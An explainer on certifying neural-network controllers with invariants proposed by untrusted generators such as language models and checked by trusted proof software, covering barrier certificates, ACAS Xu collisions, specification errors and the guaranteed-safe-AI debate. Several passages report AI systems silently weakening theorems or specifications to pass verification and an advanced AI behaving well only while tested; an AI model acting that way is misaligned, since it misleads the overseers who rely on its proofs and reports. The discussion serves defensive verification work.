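# Certifying learned controllers with invariants proposed by language models and checked by trusted software

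## Inductive invariants, proof checkers and learned controllers

A controller is a program that reads a machine's state, often many times a second, and determines what the machine does next. Examples include cruise control and the software that keeps a drone level. Engineers have traditionally written controllers by hand from equations that describe the machine. They now also train them, usually as neural networks, but reading a trained network doesn't show whether it is safe. A certificate is meant to show this with a computer-checkable mathematical proof that the machine never does certain dangerous things while the network controls it.

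The statement to prove is a safety property, meaning that the system never enters a given set of bad states. A state is the list of numbers that determines what can happen next, such as a car's position and speed. For example, "the car never hits the lorry ahead" is a safety property, but "the car eventually reaches the exit" is not, because no single state violates it.

Panja and Platzer (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Safety Verification of Continuous Dynamical Systems*, call invariants the key to establishing safety over an unbounded time. The kind that matters is the inductive invariant, a set of states that proves a system safe if it meets three conditions:

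- It contains every starting state.
- No step of the system leads from a state inside the set to a state outside it.
- It contains no bad state.

Strictly, the conditions on starting states and on steps make the set an inductive invariant, and the condition on bad states makes it useful. The system starts inside the set and no step takes it out, so it never reaches a bad state. This is mathematical induction on the number of steps, which is why the invariant is called inductive.

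### True but not inductive

A program with two variables starts with x = 0 and y = 1, and at each step it adds y to x. So x takes the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the statement "x is never negative" is true.

It is not inductive, though. The state x = 0, y = −5 satisfies "x is not negative", but one step later x is −5. The program never reaches that state, because y is always 1, but the statement does not constrain y, and the step condition covers every state in the set, reachable or not. A state inside the candidate set with a step that leads out of it is called a counterexample to induction.

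We can fix this by adding the condition "y is never negative". If x and y are both at least zero, then x + y is at least zero and y has not changed, so the step leads to another state in the set. The starting state is also in the set, and no state in the set has a negative x. The smaller set is therefore an inductive invariant, which proves the original statement.

This is the usual situation. Dai, Gan and colleagues (2013) observe in *Barrier Certificates Revisited* that a safety property is in general an invariant but not an inductive one, so somebody has to find the missing part. Sometimes the parts can be added one at a time. In the program above, "y is not negative" is inductive by itself, so it can be added first. In *Understanding IC3*, Bradley gives a loop where adding parts one at a time fails. Both variables start at 1, each step replaces both with x + y, and the goal is to show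 that y stays at least 1. Neither "x ≥ 0" nor "y ≥ 1" is inductive alone, because each is guaranteed to hold after a step only if both held before it. The two are inductive together, so they must be found together.

Every safe system has at least one inductive invariant, the set of all states it can reach. Monniaux (2017) makes this point in *On the decidability of the existence of polyhedral invariants in transition systems* and adds that this set is generally far too complex to work with. Ghorbal, Sogokon and Platzer (2015) explain in *A Hierarchy of Proof Rules for Checking Positive Invariance* that a larger invariant with a simpler description works just as well, provided it contains the initial states and excludes the unsafe ones.

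### Barrier certificates

A physical system has real-valued quantities and usually moves continuously, so its invariants are regions of space. The sign of a function is a convenient way to describe such a region. A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that is at most zero on every starting state and above zero on every unsafe state. It must also satisfy a condition which ensures that the system cannot cross from B ≤ 0 to B > 0, so the region where B ≤ 0 is the invariant.

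That further condition depends on how the model treats time. In discrete time the system moves from one state to the next in steps, and *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) requires that B never increases over a step, from any state. One of its examples is small enough to check by hand. Each step turns the pair (x₁, x₂) into (−0.01x₂, 0.01x₁). The starting states have x₁ between 0.1 and 0.4 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.55, while the unsafe states have x₁ between 0.45 and 0.5 and x₂ between 0.6 and 1. A language model proposed the certificate B = x₁² + x₂² − 0.5. The sum of squares is at most 0.4625 on the starting states and at least 0.5625 on the unsafe ones, so B is negative on the starting states and positive on the unsafe ones. Each step divides the sum by ten thousand, so B never increases, and no run from a starting state can ever reach an unsafe one.

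In continuous time, a differential equation specifies the system's direction of motion rather than a next state, so the condition concerns the rate at which B changes as the system moves. Taheri and colleagues require this rate to be negative wherever B = 0. The reasoning comes from Prajna and Jadbabaie, who introduced the method in 2004 in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*. Any path from a starting state to an unsafe one would take B from zero or below to above zero. Since B changes continuously, it would have to rise through zero somewhere, which is impossible because B is always falling when it equals zero.

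The argument doesn't require solving the differential equation, which is a large part of the method's appeal because solutions are often much more complicated than the equations they come from. Platzer and Tan (2019), in *Differential Equation Invariance Axiomatization*, compare this to a program loop, whose body may be a couple of lines although nobody could write out everything it does over all its iterations. Simulation, by contrast, follows particular paths for a limited time. A thousand simulated runs without a crash are evidence about those runs and, with some statistics, about how rare crashes are, but they don't cover untried starting states or what happens after the simulation stops.

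Prajna and Jadbabaie's main theorem required only that the rate of change of B be at most zero where B = 0, which is not enough to guarantee safety. Suppose a point moves to the right along a line at speed 1, starting at −1 or further left, with everything from 1 onwards unsafe, and take B = x³. The rate of change of B is 3x², which is zero at x = 0, so the condition holds, yet the point still reaches the unsafe region. Sogokon, Ghorbal and colleagues, in *Vector Barrier Certificates and Comparison Systems*, point out that the inequality needs to be strict, and that a later overview article copied the unsound version. A program that correctly checked the original condition would have accepted a worthless certificate, so one has to trust the conditions as well as the software that checks them.

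Prajna and Jadbabaie also gave a version that is sound when the rate of change of B is at most zero, provided this holds at every state and not just where B = 0. For example, consider a car braking towards a stationary lorry. Let d be the gap between them, v the car's speed and b its deceleration under full braking, and let the bad states be those with d below zero. The physics of stopping suggests B = v² − 2bd, which is at most zero exactly when the car can still stop within the gap. At 20 metres per second, with b at 5 metres per second squared, the gap has to be at least 40 metres. Under full braking the v² term falls at the rate 2bv while the shrinking gap raises B at the same rate, so B stays constant and the car stays safe. This B fails the strict condition because its rate of change is zero, not negative. Both versions are sufficient conditions, and each is satisfied by some functions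 that fail the other.

Some safe systems have no barrier certificate of the usual kind. Sogokon and colleagues give an example that is nearly a continuous version of the x and y program. It has two variables, each changing at a rate equal to the other's value. Both start at or below zero, and the unsafe states are those where x₁ is positive. The set where both variables are at or below zero is an inductive invariant, so the system is safe. Yet no single polynomial B works, because the boundary of its region would have to run along the whole line x₁ = 0, including the half from which the system moves into the unsafe states. Because a search may cover the wrong kind of function, failing to find a certificate is no evidence that a system is unsafe, as Dai and colleagues also stress.

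### Why the finder needs no trust

Finding an invariant is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every system. If any set of states may serve as an invariant, this follows because a system has a suitable invariant exactly when it is safe, and deciding whether an arbitrary program is safe is as hard as deciding whether it halts.

Restricting the shape of the set sometimes helps. Monniaux shows that the question becomes decidable for convex polyhedra, which are regions with flat sides and no dents, if one fixes a maximum number of sides. Without that limit it is undecidable again, at least for programs with linear updates and polynomial conditions on their steps. Monniaux proves this by adding two counters to an arbitrary machine, t for the number of steps so far and y for the running total 1 + 2 + … + t, so that every point of the run lies on a parabola.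 Any state below the parabola is made to lead to the bad state. A polyhedron that proves safety must therefore stay on or above the curve, which forces every point of the run to be one of its corners. Since a polyhedron has only finitely many corners, a suitable one exists if and only if the machine halts.

In *On the Monniaux Problem in Abstract Interpretation*, Fijalkow, Lefaucheux and colleagues (2019) prove that the problem is undecidable for even simpler programs. These programs have no conditions and two linear updates, either of which may happen at any step, and the candidate invariants are finite unions of polyhedra. With a single linear update, the problem is decidable if the sets include their boundaries. Even then, the chosen shape can rule out a useful invariant. For example, when a point rotates around a circle by an angle that never brings it back to the same place, the circle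 is an invariant, but the only finite union of polyhedra that works is the whole plane.

Monniaux notes that, for most families of sets, listing all the candidates and checking each in turn will eventually find a suitable invariant if one exists. But the procedure runs forever if none exists, and usually takes impractically long even if one does. A source of good guesses would help.

Checking a guessed invariant involves conditions on the starting states, the bad states and one step from an arbitrary state inside the set. These conditions stay the same size however long the system runs. Each becomes a formula, called a proof obligation. *Finding Inductive Loop Invariants using Large Language Models* (Kamath, Senthilnathan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a loop that moves n units from x to y one at a time. Its invariant is "x + y = n and x ≥ 0", and its three obligations go to an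 SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers has a solution. The solver searches for values that violate an obligation and returns "unsat" if there are none.

Invariants for physical systems are almost as easy to check. When the differential equations and the candidate invariant use only polynomials, the check reduces to arithmetic that an algorithm can always decide, and *Differential Equation Axiomatization* (2018) describes the search for invariants as "the only remaining challenge". Platzer and Tan note that the arithmetic becomes undecidable once it includes sines and cosines, which appear in most models of anything that turns. Even when the arithmetic is decidable, Panja and Platzer warn that the decision procedures can time out on a valid certificate. In both cases the checker may fail to confirm a valid candidate, but it won't accept an invalid one.

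This gap between finding and checking allows a division of labour. The generator proposes an invariant or a proof, and the checker is the program that accepts or rejects the proposal. If the checker is sound, meaning that it accepts only what is true, a bad generator can waste time but cannot make an unsafe system pass. This holds whether the candidate came from an expert, a random search or a language model.

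Engineers needed to check proposed invariants well before language models came along. The standard way to find barrier certificates is numerical optimisation, and according to Sogokon and colleagues, rounding errors leave most of the certificates it generates "subtly incorrect".

### From Automath to proof-carrying code

The idea of separating proposing from checking comes from mathematics. In 1967 the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn began Automath, a formal language for writing statements and proofs, with a program that checked them. The essay *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) traces this approach from Automath through Robin Milner's LCF in the 1970s and Coq (now Rocq) in the 1980s to current systems such as Lean. In these systems, a person or a machine constructs the proof by any means available, and a small program verifies that every step follows from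 the rules of logic.

Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in the 1990s, turned the idea into a security measure. The supplier of a program must also supply a proof that it is safe to run. The recipient checks the proof, and so has to trust the checker but not the supplier or the compiler. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) tried to minimize the amount of code the recipient must trust. Its system had fewer than 2,700 lines that had to be correct, compared with 36,000 in an earlier proof-carrying system and between 50,000 and 200,000 in ordinary Java virtual machines of the time, which also had to protect a computer from foreign code.

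About 1,865 of those lines are the specification, which consists of the logic, a description of how the processor executes instructions, and the definition of "safe". The specification is longer than the rest of the checker, and it cannot be moved to the untrusted side. Appel and colleagues explain that an adversary who could choose the theorem would substitute an irrelevant or vacuous one and then give a valid proof of it. Language models still pose this danger. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes a 7,800-line proof that a language model wrote in about four days, and reports that such models sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove.

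### Controllers that come out of training

A learned controller is one whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. It is usually a neural network that takes the state as a list of numbers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple operation to each sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The output of the last layer is the action. Training adjusts the weights until the actions score well, for instance over many simulated drives.

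Safety is a property of the closed loop, not of such a network alone. The network only turns states into actions, and the same action, such as accelerating gently, is harmless on an empty road but can be fatal three metres behind a lorry. In the closed loop, the controller and the plant (the physical system under control, as described by a mathematical model) act on each other over time. The controller chooses an action from the current state, the action changes the state, and the new state goes back into the controller. In the car example, the region where v² ≤ 2bd is an invariant under full braking. If only the controller changes, and it applies an acceleration a instead, B = v² − 2bd rises at the rate 2v(a + b). The car then leaves the region as soon as it touches the edge, so the region is no longer an invariant.

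An engineer can often read the invariant almost directly from the source code of a hand-written controller, for example from a line that applies full braking once v² reaches 2bd. Monniaux mentions extracting useful inequalities from the program text as one of the established ways to find invariants. This is harder with a neural network, whose program text is the same few lines of multiplication and addition however well it drives, because the differences are in the weights. There may be thousands or millions of weights, and no single one need correspond to a stopping distance or anything else an engineer would recognise.

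The invariant therefore has to come from elsewhere, most naturally from the plant and the property. A generator can propose v² ≤ 2bd without access to the network, because the formula comes from the physics of braking. The remaining step is to prove that the network outputs full braking in every one of the infinitely many states on the edge of the region. A real controller acts only at intervals, so it also needs some margin to cover the time between readings. The proof concerns what the network computes, so it needs different tools from those that check the invariant.

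A certificate for a learned controller thus needs four things:

1. A safety property, together with a model of the plant precise enough for the property to have a definite meaning.
2. An inductive invariant that contains the starting states and no bad ones. An untrusted generator may supply it.
3. A proof that the network's actions keep the plant inside the invariant, for every state in it and not just for a sample.
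4. A checker that somebody has good reason to trust, which examines both the invariant and the proof about the network.

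## Stating the property and the model to be checked

A checker decides whether a proof establishes a given statement about a given model. It can't decide whether the statement and model are the right ones, so people have to settle that first by other means. For a controller, they need to write down seven things. The examples below again use the braking car, which needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. In each example the proof is correct, but the statement or the model is wrong.

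- Starting states. Suppose the proof assumes an initial gap of at least 40 metres. A car that changes lanes and ends up 25 metres behind the lorry starts outside that set, so the proof does not apply to it.
- Unsafe states. If d is the distance between the centres of the two vehicles rather than between their bumpers, d reaches zero only when the car is halfway through the lorry. A proof that d never falls below zero is then compatible with a crash.
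- Plant equations. On a wet road where the brakes manage only 3 metres per second squared, the car needs 67 metres. The region in the proof is no longer an invariant of the real car.
- Disturbances, meaning influences that the controller does not choose and the model does not predict exactly, such as wind, slopes and other drivers. A model that leaves them out gives a proof about a world without them. A model that allows too much is also useless, because then no controller passes. Nothing can protect an aircraft from a faster one whose pilot is determined to ram it.
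- Sensing. The controller acts on measurements, not on the true state. A radar that reads 2 metres too long makes a 38-metre gap look like 40, and the car reaches the lorry at about 4.5 metres per second.
- Reaction time. Half a second between the reading and the braking uses up 10 metres. A proof that treats braking as instantaneous leaves those metres out.
- Horizon, the length of time that the property covers. A proof about the first ten seconds leaves the eleventh open. An inductive invariant covers unlimited time, but the assumptions about brakes and sensors then have to hold for unlimited time too.

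None of these mistakes makes a checker reject the proof, and some of them make the proof easier to find. Sensing needs particular care when a neural network sits between the sensor and the controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends writing down the units, coordinate system, period of validity and uncertainty of everything the network passes to the controller, and what the network should report when it cannot give a reliable answer.

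### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second it issues one of five advisories to the aircraft it protects, known as the ownship: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn. Its designers computed the advisories in advance and stored them in a lookup table. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) reports that the table still took up 2 gigabytes after downsampling, which may be too much for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table, which together take up about 5 megabytes.

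These networks became a standard test for tools that prove statements about neural networks. One well-known property is that if the other aircraft (the intruder) is straight ahead and approaching, the network advises a turn. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes ten such properties, split into 186 test cases, and allows each tool 116 seconds per case.

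All ten properties relate a network's input to its output at a single moment, so none can express that the two aircraft avoid each other, which is a property of the closed loop. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examines that closed-loop property directly.

The starting states are those with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (about 18.5 kilometres) apart, the distance at which the system becomes active. The unsafe states are near mid-air collisions, with the aircraft at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. The ownship flies at between 100 and 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at up to 1,200. The other assumptions all favour the system: the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows each advisory exactly and at once. A real system has to handle worse conditions,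 but it should at least be safe under these.

Bak and Tran made the search manageable by rounding the state to a point on a grid before passing it to the network. Their program can then run the network on each of finitely many inputs instead of reasoning about its behaviour over a continuous region. This works for a network of any size if it has few input variables.

They also searched backwards from the collisions. They divided the unsafe states into 1,267,200 pieces by position, speed, heading, previous advisory and whether the aircraft are at the same altitude. For each piece, the program computes exactly which states lead there one second later under a given advisory, and keeps those in which the networks would issue that advisory. It then repeats the step from the states it kept. If no earlier states remain, no run from a valid start ends in that piece. If it reaches a state more than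 60,760 feet out, it has found a run from a valid start to a collision.

That run comes from the rounded system, so the program replays it on the original networks. If the aircraft don't collide there, the program makes the grid finer and tries again. Bak and Tran prove that this process ends with either a proof that the rounded system is safe or a collision in the original one.

It usually took less than a minute to find a collision in the original. They describe four in detail:

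| Ownship speed (feet per second) | Intruder speed (feet per second) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The networks advise a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the ownship is too slow to get clear. |
| 114 | 1,100 | The ownship is already clear, and the advised turns take it back into the intruder's path. |
| 964 | 1,198 | The aircraft start at different altitudes, and the networks keep advising a right turn until they collide. |
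| 111 | 390 | After more than two minutes, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right one, shortly before the collision. |

The second is the most worrying. Given the starting positions and speeds that Bak and Tran list, the aircraft would have missed each other by more than 4,000 feet if neither had turned, but with the system in use they come within 254 feet. The fourth probably comes from the way the model encodes angles. The switch happens as the intruder's bearing passes from −180 to 180 degrees, a tiny movement in the air that shifts the network's input from one end of its scale to the other.

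Random simulation would have found some of these collisions. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters and saw about 17 collisions per batch when the aircraft were at the same altitude, but only about one collision in every 14 batches when the altitudes differed. In 150 million same-altitude runs, no collision involved an ownship faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882 feet per second. They also point out that the usual measure of such systems compares the number of collisions with and without the system over many simulations. A system can do well on that measure and still cause some collisions.

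When Bak and Tran restricted the ownship's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the method produced a safety proof after 3.7 million cases and 32 minutes. The proof applies to the networks with the rounding step in front of them, so an aircraft would have to use that step too. The method also checks for collisions only once a second, and two aircraft meeting head-on at 2,400 feet per second could cross the entire 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran say that known techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time. Checking only once a second doesn't invalidate the collisions they found, since those occurred at checked moments.

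These networks came from an early prototype, not a system in service. Even so, researchers had been proving properties of them for about five years, and none of those proofs ruled out the collisions.

Later work has not settled the full problem. Sheikhi and Bak turned it into a series of eight benchmarks of increasing difficulty, with variants for position errors of 100 feet, inexact turns and delays of up to a quarter of a second. They judged the hardest version to be beyond the tools available in 2023. The assumption that intruders fly straight also matters a great deal. In their simulations, with all other conditions drawn at random, collisions were 50 to 75 times as frequent when intruders turned steadily.

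A more promising route is to choose input-output properties that together imply closed-loop safety. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, using a simplified system that tells pilots to climb or descend. For each advisory, they computed the states in which the aircraft can still avoid a collision, given that the system can reverse or strengthen the advisory a second later. If the networks pick an advisory that is safe in this sense whenever one exists, an intruder that starts in the safe region never leaves it, which makes the region an inductive invariant. Of the 42,032 queries that checked whether the networks do this, 3,957 found a counterexample.

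*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) applies similar reasoning to vertical collision avoidance, starting from advisories that earlier work had proved safe. Its method takes 47 to 300 seconds to either prove a network safe for unlimited time or list all the counterexamples.

### Vacuous proofs and useless controllers

A proof is called vacuous if no state satisfies its assumptions. The SMT solver then finds no counterexample and returns "unsat". Suppose one line of the car's model puts the braking deceleration at 5 or more, and another line, added later for wet roads, puts it at 3 or less. No car satisfies both, so every obligation holds whatever the network does, and the checker accepts even a network that accelerates into the lorry.

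An empty starting set has the same effect. If the specification requires the initial gap to be at least 40 metres and also within a sensor range of 30 metres, no starting state exists, and the safety property holds trivially because there are no runs. The constant function B = 1 is then a valid barrier certificate, since it is positive on every unsafe state, never equals zero, and has no starting states on which it must be negative. A certificate this simple should make a reviewer suspicious, but a generator could also return a complicated one.

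A property can also be satisfiable and still too weak. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, give the example of a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Similarly, a controller that never lets a car move will never hit the lorry. The proof of this isn't vacuous, because the system has real states and real runs, but the controller is useless for driving.

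This matters more when a training process optimises against the checker. Amster and colleagues describe AlphaVerus, a system that tries to write a trivial program for each specification, because a model rewarded for verified code otherwise learns to weaken the specification.

### Errors in machine-written specifications

The checker does not protect against a wrongly stated property, so if language models write the property as well as the invariant, it is important to know how often they get the property wrong.

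In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) asked six models to translate 15 requirements from real software documents into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always or eventually hold. Each model translated each requirement five times, and 63 to 83 per cent of first attempts were correct, depending on the model.

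Accuracy varied widely between requirements. One requirement allowed manual override except when either of two conditions held, and only 17 per cent of its translations were right. A typical wrong translation amounted to "if neither condition holds, override is permitted". This formula sounds like the requirement but never forbids override, because when either condition holds, it is true whether or not the system permits override. Of the 450 formulas, 23 had an error that could make them true of a system that breaks the requirement. These errors are the dangerous ones for a certifier, since someone will at least notice an error that makes a good system fail.

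Older models did worse. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that GPT-4o dropped the "eventually" from an aerospace requirement about navigation outputs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that models get the syntax right far more often than the meaning. On one planning benchmark, GPT-4o captured the intended meaning 24.8 per cent of the time, and the best fine-tuned model did so 34.2 per cent of the time. The survey found no study with an error rate below 10 per cent in open-ended domains.

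A further difficulty is that the system being certified may itself be wrong. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models 903 faulty C programs, each with its requirement but no mention of the fault, and asked for specifications. A faithful specification should make verification fail, because the program doesn't meet the requirement. Each model produced a valid and faithful specification for only about a quarter of the programs.

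Most of the rest failed harmlessly or were impossible to classify. But 4.5 per cent of GPT-5.5's syntactically valid specifications and 17 per cent of GPT-5.4-mini's passed verification, which amounts to proving a faulty program correct. Usually the model had copied the program's mistake into the specification rather than leaving something out. Wang and colleagues ran the models with reasoning switched off, so a careful user of a current model may well do better.

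This suggests separating the job of writing the safety property from the job of proposing invariants. Whoever writes the property should work from the requirement without looking at the controller. The untrusted generator that proposes invariants can use any information, including the controller.

Published specifications have similar problems. According to Amster and colleagues, when the makers of a large benchmark for verified code reviewed its specifications manually, they judged roughly one in ten to be too weak and another one in six to be a poor translation.

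### Testing a specification

No test can show that a specification is right, but several cheap ones can show that it is wrong.

The first test should be a controller known to be bad. A car that never brakes should fail, and the checker should produce a crash as the counterexample. If the car passes, the property is vacuous or close to it. A car that brakes one metre too late tests more finely whether the edge of the unsafe region is in the right place. Known accidents are also useful tests. Any new model of ACAS Xu, for example, should reproduce the collisions that Bak and Tran found. These tests need an actual counterexample, because a checker can also reject a controller by running out of time.

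An SMT solver can easily detect contradictory assumptions by searching for a state that satisfies all of them. If no such state exists, every proof that rests on the assumptions is worthless. If the solver finds one, somebody should check that it is realistic. For example, a car 3 kilometres long may satisfy the formulas, but it suggests that a unit is wrong. A single state is weak evidence, so it also helps to take real situations from driving records and confirm that they belong to the starting set. Recorded runs can test the plant equations too. If the real car did something that the model rules out, the model is wrong. Zheng and colleagues likewise recommend checking machine-written specifications for satisfiability, agreement with observed behaviour and a traceable link to the requirements.

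A controller that keeps the car parked can satisfy a safety property, so each safety property needs a performance property as well, for instance that on an empty road the car reaches 20 metres per second within 15 seconds. Simulation is usually enough to check the performance property, because it is meant to expose useless controllers, which tend to fail it immediately.

The last test is to have someone else put the formula into words. Amster and colleagues automated this and evaluated it on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements. One language model describes the formal statement in plain English without being given the requirement, and a second model compares the description with the requirement. Averaged over faithful and unfaithful pairs, the method gave the right verdict 88 to 93 per cent of the time, compared with 80 to 84 per cent for a single model given both texts at once.

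The procedure caught 6 to 9 percentage points fewer of the mismatches when the first model was given the requirement, presumably because the requirement biased its description. People reading a formula are likely to be biased in the same way, so it makes sense to choose a reader who hasn't seen the requirement. But with the strongest comparison model that Amster and colleagues tried, a variant of the procedure had almost no advantage over a single well-informed call. Their examples are also short, and a plant model with pages of equations would be harder to put into words.

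### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending this method from cars and aircraft to advanced AI in general, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Because the world is uncertain, the verifier would often prove a bound on the probability of harm. One example is a DNA synthesis machine that makes a sequence only if there is a proof that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit.

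The main argument for proof over testing is that an intelligent opponent can defeat tests. A person may find an input that the testers missed. An advanced AI system may recognise when it is being tested and behave well until the test is over. A proof covers every case in the model, and even a very intelligent system cannot do what is provably impossible. The approach also gets stronger as AI improves, because better AI finds proofs faster and nobody has to trust the AI that found them.

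ARIA, a British public agency that funds research, built a programme around the idea. The agency planned a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would reduce the risks from other AI agents, with quantitative guarantees like the ones people expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation.

Critics mostly accept the logic, but they object that the world model and the specification are the unsolved part, and that a verifier helps with neither. Engineers used formal verification on software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021, but they proved that the design had no bugs of certain kinds, not that the rover would land. Despite enormous investment in driverless cars, none comes with a proof that it will not crash.

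Biology is much harder. To prove that a new virus is harmless, one would need a reliable model of what it does in a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says the biological knowledge required is wildly beyond the state of the art. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but doesn't see it as a substitute for work on AI safety, and thinks developers who built only such tools would lose out to those building general AI.

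Proponents reply that formal methods have been rare because they needed scarce experts, and that AI is removing that obstacle. This partly answers the point about driverless cars, but easier proofs don't fill gaps in our knowledge of biology. Proponents also argue that a world model only has to be cautious, not exact. If nobody knows whether a sequence is dangerous, the model can treat it as a risk, and the machine won't make it.

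A synthesis machine that refuses everything it cannot prove harmless would be as useless as the parked car, because it would refuse almost everything, including most of what laboratories need. Its owners would then want to relax the limit, and they would have only expert judgement about biology to guide them, so the guarantee would be no better than that judgement.

ACAS Xu is close to a best case for specification. Seven numbers describe the situation, the physics takes a few lines, and one sentence can define the unsafe states. The answer still depends heavily on what one assumes about the other pilot. No comparable formula exists for "harm to people". So the critics seem right that guarantees against open-ended harms are a long way off, but the proponents have a good case wherever the physics is well understood or the whole system is software.

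The British programme has moved in roughly this direction. ARIA (2025) explained that it had stopped selecting a team for its machine-learning track because it expected many of the relevant capabilities to arrive soon anyway. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, reports that £18 million meant for that track went to verification tools instead. International agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, and the first applications would be in cybersecurity, where much of what must be modelled is other programs.

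Ammann also writes that as proof search scales up, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which is close to the critics' view of the problem. Whether people can audit those well enough with AI's help remains in dispute. The programme is developing tools that show reviewers hidden assumptions and edge cases, and monitors that compare incoming observations with the model while a system runs. Its longer-term targets still include electricity grids and clinical trials, and it is due to finish at the end of 2027.

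## Choosing a checker that can be trusted

Once the statement and the model are right, the certificate's reliability depends on the checker rejecting false proofs. A checker is a program and can have bugs, so a certifier needs to know its trusted base, which is all the software, hardware and assumptions whose failure could invalidate an accepted proof.

### Drawing the trusted base

A component belongs in the trusted base if its worst possible failure could make the checker accept a false claim. In the braking car example, a language model proposes v² ≤ 2bd, a script writes out the proof obligations, and an SMT solver searches for counterexamples. The language model is outside the trusted base, because a bad formula should only lead to a rejection. The script is inside, because if it drops a minus sign, even a correct solver will check the wrong formula. The solver is inside too, along with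 the compiler that built it and the computer that runs it.

Appel and colleagues applied this test strictly, and their checker has fewer than 2,700 lines that must be correct. They used no software libraries, because a library would count towards the total. They also kept the checker short enough for a person to inspect as machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The axioms had to count too, because one careless line in their logic can declare an object that proves every formula, and a supplier who could add such a line could prove anything. Definitions count only if the theorem's statement uses them, directly or through other definitions. Suppliers can define whatever they like inside the proof.

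The format of the proof affects the size of the checker. Many formats let the writer omit details that a program can reconstruct, but the checker then needs complicated code to reconstruct them. Spelling everything out can make the proof exponentially longer. Appel and colleagues avoided this growth by sending the proof as a graph in which repeated parts appear only once. Their proofs were somewhat larger than proofs with details omitted, but their checker was much simpler.

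They also cite a study of the first web browsers that could run Java, which found about one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, 2,700 lines would contain about one bug and 200,000 lines would contain more than 60. So a small checker may well have a bug, but somebody can read all of its code to look for one.

The trusted base grows again if the verified program itself has to run. *Who watches the watchers* (2026) describes bugs in the code around lean-zip, a compression program with machine-checked proofs. A crafted 156-byte ZIP file makes Lean's runtime, the supporting C code whose correctness the proofs assume, write past the end of a 23-byte buffer. A controller or safety monitor compiled from Lean would also depend on this runtime.

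### LCF kernels and stored proofs

*The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) compares two classic ways to keep a proof assistant's trusted base small.

One design for a trustworthy checker goes back to Robin Milner. In 1972 Milner's proof assistant at Stanford kept running out of memory, because it stored every proof in full on a machine that could address little more than a megabyte. For its successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner decided to keep the theorems and throw away the proofs. The system has a data type for theorems, and only a small set of functions, the kernel, can create values of that type. Each function applies one rule of logic. For example, one takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". If its inputs don't fit, it returns an error. The rest of the system can call these functions in any order and can be full of bugs, but the programming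 language prevents it from making a theorem any other way. Isabelle works like this, as does KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for systems that involve differential equations.

The other way meets what Paulson and others call the de Bruijn criterion, after the creator of Automath. The code that finds the proof writes every logical step to a proof object, and a small separate program checks each step. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes a teaching system whose checker has 234 lines. When this checker reaches a step that introduces an implication, it confirms that the statement to be proved has the form "A implies B", then checks that the rest of the object proves B with A as an assumption. Lean and Rocq broadly work the same way.

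Storing proofs takes space. The exported proofs of mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, come to 5.9 gigabytes, according to the Kernel Arena, a public test of proof checkers for Lean. But anyone who doubts a stored proof can write their own checker and run it on the proof. An LCF system doesn't store proofs to recheck, so a sceptic has to trust its kernel. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on Paulson's blog Machine Logic, acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle, which has an LCF kernel, as in many other proof assistants.

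Paulson thinks advocates of stored proofs are too pleased with themselves, and that both designs neglect the proof script that people write. A readable script lets a mathematician follow the argument without trusting any computer. It can also expose a wrong definition, because the steps then don't go as expected. Checking a proof by reading its script is realistic for something as short as the braking argument, but much less so for the enormous proofs that language models can now produce.

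Stored proofs are data, which is an advantage when the generator is untrusted, though Paulson doesn't stress it. An LCF proof is a program that runs alongside the kernel, so a hostile one could try to tamper with the kernel instead of passing its checks. Storing proofs as data only helps if somebody checks them separately. A 2026 audit of Lambda Lab, a sibling of Peano Lab, found that four defects together let the interactive part announce a finished proof that was false. Lambda Lab had taken the proof-finding code's own report of success as final.

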